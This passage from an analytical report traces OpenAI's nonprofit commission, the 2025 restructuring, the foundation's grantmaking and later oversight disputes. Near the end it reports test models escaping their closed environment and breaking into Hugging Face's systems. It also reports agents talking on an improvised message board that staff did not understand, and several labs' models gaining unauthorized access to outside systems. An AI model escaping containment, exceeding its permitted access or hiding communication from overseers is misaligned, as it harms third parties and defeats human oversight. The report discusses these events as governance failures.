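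The commission and OpenAI's former employees also worried about different dangers. The former employees argued that the nonprofit should keep control so that it can decide what happens if the company builds AGI. The commission was more concerned with surveillance, disinformation, job losses and the unpaid use of people's data. It wrote that the risk "goes beyond misalignment" (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) "and toward amplification" of existing inequalities. Both sets of risks fall within a mission to benefit all of humanity. Funding outside research would help with either, but it would not give the nonprofit the power to delay an unsafe product, and the commission did not ask for that power.

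In April, Rose Chan Loui had worried that OpenAI would turn the nonprofit into a typical corporate foundation. The commission partly shared her dislike of that model. It wanted long-term grants, limits on how long staff could hold the power to award them, and a role for local institutions in deciding where the money went. One of its more adventurous examples was an "AI dividend", a payment to residents of a tribal or rural region where automation had displaced workers. It also asked for a "substantial" fast emergency fund for community organizations but didn't specify an amount. These proposals would make the foundation unusual, but they don't answer Chan Loui's legal objection, which was to replacing oversight of AGI with grantmaking. The commission's support for the nonprofit's oversight role partly answers that objection.

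### Zingale's case for the report

Zingale's AP interview is the fullest public defence of the report by any of its authors. The AP has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its April story, carried by MarketBeat as *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*. The AP's July story does not read like promotion, since it notes that OpenAI had not revealed the size of the nonprofit's stake.

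In April, Zingale had talked about giving community groups access to AI. By July he was also talking about who should govern it. He said AI is "too important to entrust to any one sector", whether government or business, and that the nonprofit model instead allows for "a common sector" in which people can take part democratically. The report describes this as a civic arena in which public values shape private innovation and people share responsibility for the results.

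This is a real argument for keeping a nonprofit in charge. Shareholders expect a return, and a government agency might use AI for political ends, while a charity must by law serve its stated purpose. But charitable status alone does not make an organization democratic. The public does not elect OpenAI's directors, and the attorneys general who supervise them belong to the government sector that Zingale did not want to rely on alone. For ordinary people to have power in a common sector, they would need something like board seats or a vote. The commission recommended feedback systems, regional hubs and ways to express dissent, and it wanted "everyday people" on the nonprofit's staff, but it did not reserve any board seats for them.

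Zingale also said that many people the commission met felt in the dark about AI. They wanted to know how companies develop it: "where are the important choices being made and who's making them?" The commission responded by treating AI literacy as necessary for taking part in public life, and suggested paying teachers, artists and clergy to explain the technology. This would help people understand how companies develop AI, but learning who holds power at OpenAI would not by itself give them any influence over who holds it.

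Zingale also said the commission had specifically recommended money for theater, art and health because OpenAI needed to dedicate some of its resources to "human to human activities". The report credits Huerta with the case for the arts, which she thought could heal fear and division by bringing people together. According to Zingale, she had also told the commission that its challenge was to make AI a blessing and not a curse. She may also have influenced the proposals for worker cooperatives and union-run apprenticeships, though the report does not say who suggested them. SFist had wondered whether OpenAI would listen to her, but the July report shows only that her fellow commissioners did.

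Zingale defended the proposal to require that a human always lead the nonprofit, calling it serious and "a sign of the times". The report's reason is that nobody can delegate to "non-sentient agents" the moral authority to look after the public's interests. The rule would not burden OpenAI in the short term and would not address the critics' immediate concern, which was whether the humans already in charge had conflicts of interest.

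### The board's response

OpenAI's board responded on July 17, the day the commission released its report. In a statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2025), the board thanked the members of the "independent" commission for their extensive work. It called community leaders' contributions "valuable input" and said it remained committed to "listening, learning, and building in partnership" with people on the front lines of change.

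The board neither adopted nor rejected any of the ten recommendations, and it set no date for deciding. It repeated the April description of the commission's task as gathering feedback on how "OpenAI's philanthropy can address long-term systemic issues". It wanted a nonprofit that was, in OpenAI's words, "well-resourced, mission-led, and responsive", but did not mention a fair valuation, conflict-of-interest rules or the attorneys general.

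## What happened after the report, July 2025 to December 2026

The board's statement made no commitments, but that same month OpenAI acted on one part of the commission's advice by promising $50 million for nonprofits and other mission-driven organizations. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* describes the money as a response to feedback the commission had gathered.

The terms of the restructuring remained largely private. In August 2025, a group that included Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking the company to disclose them. They wanted to know whether the nonprofit would keep full control and what would happen to profits above the old caps. Much of the answer became public in October, when OpenAI completed the restructuring.

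### The October 2025 agreement

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, puts the originally proposed stake at 10 to 20 percent. The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the final deal was fair to the nonprofit.

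Rob Bonta agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission or sell the business. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

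The commission's report had left out specific powers like these. There is little reason to credit the commission with them, since OpenAI's lawyers had offered Bonta several in May and the memorandum does not mention the commission. But the memorandum does partly overlap with the report. OpenAI had to adopt conflict-of-interest policies, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, though the commission had wanted the nonprofit to do the reporting. The commission had also wanted guaranteed money for the nonprofit's programs, whereas the memorandum guarantees the nonprofit free access to the company's staff, research and technology. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

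The agreement did much less to separate the nonprofit's board from the company's. At first, only Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, had to stay off the company's board. One more nonprofit director had to do so within a year, and the rest could sit on both boards. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

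Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board and also sits on the company's, has argued that the structure keeps "mission-focused governance" at the center, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). His argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know more about its plans than outsiders would. But the nonprofit's board is supposed to replace the company's directors if they neglect the mission, and most of its members would have to replace themselves because they sit on both boards.

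In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said his office had secured concessions that would protect the charitable assets and give priority to safety. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain had asked him to keep the nonprofit in charge. Their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan.

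### The People-First AI Fund

OpenAI took applications for its $50 million People-First AI Fund while the lawyers were finishing the agreement. Applications opened on September 8, 2025, and closed a month later. The form had four short questions, and nearly 3,000 organizations applied. In December the nonprofit awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, about one in fourteen, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The average grant was about $195,000, and recipients could spend it on any part of their work.

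The board directed the remaining $9.5 million itself, mostly to health organizations that were already using AI. Recipients included Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven; Every Cure, which searches about 3,000 approved drugs for new uses; and a genetics research center at Boston Children's Hospital. These are good causes, but a hospital research center is quite different from the community groups the commission had emphasized.

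A second $50 million followed in October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C., working on community services, arts or local journalism. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, in California's Central Valley, is testing AI to take in new clients and produce material in several languages. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. The national spread is also weak evidence against the former employee's remark that the charitable plan felt like a bribe to California.

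Sharon Goldman had wondered in April 2025 whether nonprofits would end up buying OpenAI's products. The fund's rules address that worry fairly well, since grantees can use any company's tools or none, and their choice does not affect whether they get a grant. But *Committing to communities*, the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 call for applications, asks for "a genuine interest" in learning about AI or using it. This partly conflicts with Zingale's argument for funding theater and art, that OpenAI should support "human to human activities". A theater could win a grant and then decide against using AI, but one with no interest in AI from the start would be a weak applicant.

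### How $50 million compares with the stake

Fifty million dollars is about 0.04 percent of $130 billion, and both rounds of the fund together come to less than 0.1 percent. Anyone who suspected that OpenAI would give California's nonprofits a small gift while much larger interests were at stake could cite these figures.

The comparison is incomplete, however, because the nonprofit could not simply spend $130 billion. Almost all of it was shares in a single company that had not gone public. The nonprofit began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and a listing should make the shares easier to sell. Selling ordinary shares need not weaken the nonprofit's control, because its power to appoint directors comes from the special class of stock.

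The fund is also a small part of the nonprofit's planned giving. The nonprofit promised at least $1 billion over about a year, and the second round of community grants is a twentieth of that. Inside Philanthropy lists a forthcoming $100 million for life sciences, with a focus on Alzheimer's disease, more than $130 million for "AI resilience", and an initial $250 million for work on AI's economic effects. The nonprofit has also committed $25 billion over the longer term to curing disease and AI resilience, equal to about 19 percent of the original value of the stake. In September 2026, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets.

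Some of this money goes to problems that the former OpenAI employees cared about. OpenAI says the resilience program covers independent testing of AI models and research on making them safer. The commission had asked for both. The nonprofit also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the effective altruism movement, to run its health grants. Fortune (2026) notes that this movement has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over its vision for AI.

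The nonprofit's first tax filing since the restructuring is better evidence of its giving than its promises are. The New York Times obtained the filing and reported on it on December 1, 2026. According to the Times report, as quoted by Slashdot, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It granted about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.025 percent of the total, although it had owned the new shares for only two months.

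Spending rose sharply in 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, reports that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. That is still less than one percent of its assets. American tax law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The nonprofit is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it, but the rule shows roughly how much other large charities have to spend.

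### Zingale's work for the fund

Zingale stayed on after the commission reported. According to OpenAI, he helped the nonprofit turn the commission's recommendations into a working fund, and his former colleagues on the commission joined outside grant experts and advisers in choosing the first recipients. The reviewers read every application, and people rather than software made the selections.

In July 2025, Zingale defended the commission's independence by pointing out that it had no contact with Sam Altman. By the end of the year, he had worked for a nonprofit whose board includes Altman. This does not show that OpenAI influenced the report. It would be damaging if OpenAI had offered him the work while he was still writing the report, but his doing the work afterwards is not evidence that OpenAI did so.

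There were also practical reasons to ask him. He and the commissioners had just spent three months listening to community organizations, and a board of technology and finance executives would have known much less about those organizations. If Zingale had left, critics could have complained that OpenAI had shelved the report.

But his later judgments of the fund carry less weight because he helped build it, as did the commissioners who picked its grantees. None of them can now serve as an outside judge of whether OpenAI followed their advice. The commission had also wanted local institutions to help decide where money went. The commissioners who served as reviewers knew those institutions well, but were chosen by OpenAI rather than by the communities.

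### The commission's five tests

At the end of its report, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) proposed a public report card for the nonprofit a year later. It would assess whether the board had adopted the commission's charter, money had reached civic groups, communities had a part in governance, grantmaking had changed, and other companies were behaving differently.

The commission wrote the charter as a statement of purpose for the nonprofit, separate from the older OpenAI Charter. Its three aims are to close gaps in economic opportunity, to treat understanding AI as a civic skill, and to make philanthropy something communities take part in. In July 2025, the commission called it "not yet adopted". Since then, the October agreement has required the company to publish the older OpenAI Charter, and the fund has credited the commission in its 2026 call for applications without mentioning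 the commission's charter. The fund took its name and some of its language from the commission, but that does not amount to adopting the charter.

OpenAI has responded best to the commission on funding for civic groups. It has given about $90 million to some 370 recipients through two open calls, far more than the $2.6 million in grants the nonprofit made in 2023. The grants match the commission's priorities less closely. The arts got their own category in 2026, as Dolores Huerta would have wanted, but worker power and local organizing did not. The commission had also urged the board to begin with fast emergency grants because other funders were cutting off support. The first grants came five months after the report, which is quick for a new fund but slow for emergency aid.

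Communities have gained very little say in the nonprofit's governance. By the autumn of 2026, its board had 11 members, including Altman, two bank executives, a former head of the National Security Agency and two AI safety researchers. The member closest to community work is perhaps Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who also leads the board of the Doe Fund, a New York charity for people who have been homeless or in prison. The nonprofit's grant fund opened its second round to community foundations and other organizations that pass money on to smaller groups. These organizations can choose local recipients, but only within subjects the nonprofit has set.

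The grantmaking is a more mixed case. The fund gave unrestricted money, used a short application form and preferred groups with modest budgets, all of which small nonprofits commonly ask of funders. This fit the commission's wish for a less controlling kind of philanthropy. But the commission had also wanted long-term grants, and only a few of the 2026 recipients had been funded before, so many of the first 208 groups may have received only one payment.

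The commission told the board that being a nonprofit "should set an example for the AI sector". It is too early to say much about whether other companies have followed that example, and even if a rival had improved its conduct, it would be hard to show that OpenAI's nonprofit was the reason. The events of 2026 were not encouraging. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

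### The coalition's letter and report card

These tests mostly concern how the nonprofit treats communities. The coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, was still more interested in whether the nonprofit controlled the company and had received its full share of the assets. On May 6, 2026, while Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was at trial, the coalition wrote to ask Bonta to revisit the October agreement.

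Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) summarizes the letter. The coalition argued that trial evidence showed that OpenAI's leaders judged its structure by what they stood to gain. It also said that OpenAI might not have fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets, and that messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. It asked Bonta for an independent valuation before the company went public and for a review of whether the board could provide independent oversight.

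A stock market listing would put a price on the nonprofit's shares, but it could not show whether 26 percent was the right stake for the nonprofit to receive. The attorneys general had used financial advisers to check this, and the coalition wanted someone to check it again.

Orson Aguilar's part of the argument had more legal force. He said the evidence suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" while seeking Bonta's consent. Bonta had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI disclosed everything material to his review, so proof of a material omission would give him grounds to reopen the matter. However, the press release does not identify any such omission.

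Not For Private Gain carried out its own review in September. It found some evidence that the nonprofit was using its powers, because Kolter had testified at the trial that the safety committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. It also credited the nonprofit with progress on philanthropy, "if perhaps slowly". The nonprofit had hired people to make grants, but the review found no public sign that it employed anyone to help oversee the company. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive.

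The review came after a serious failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, some of the company's staff had noticed AI agents communicating on an improvised message board but had not understood what it meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee was made up of part-time directors and had no staff of its own, so it would have found it hard to discover them independently.

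On September 9, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board only, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who sat only on that board. In October, the coalition published *OpenAI Report Card*, which refers to the May letter as the coalition's own work and grades OpenAI on its agreement with Bonta instead of on the commission's tests. The coalition concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements" on control but not the intent, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on the company's board. The two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are OpenAI customers, had joined both boards in July.

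The coalition also listed business deals involving people who govern OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras, and OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the October agreement. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. The coalition called this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes create conflicts of interest, but the list does not establish whether anyone acted improperly. That depends on who took part in the decisions and on what terms.

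The coalition complained that OpenAI had removed the mention of safety from its mission statement and closed four safety teams in about two years. The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the October agreement left the legal purpose in the nonprofit's founding certificate unchanged. The closed teams and the Hugging Face attack are stronger grounds for a poor grade.

Bonta did sue OpenAI, though not over the coalition's main complaints. On November 17, 2026, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he had accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta calls "entirely foreseeable". It names as defendants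 both the company and the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it. Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its charity law, so the case does not reopen the valuation or the makeup of the boards.
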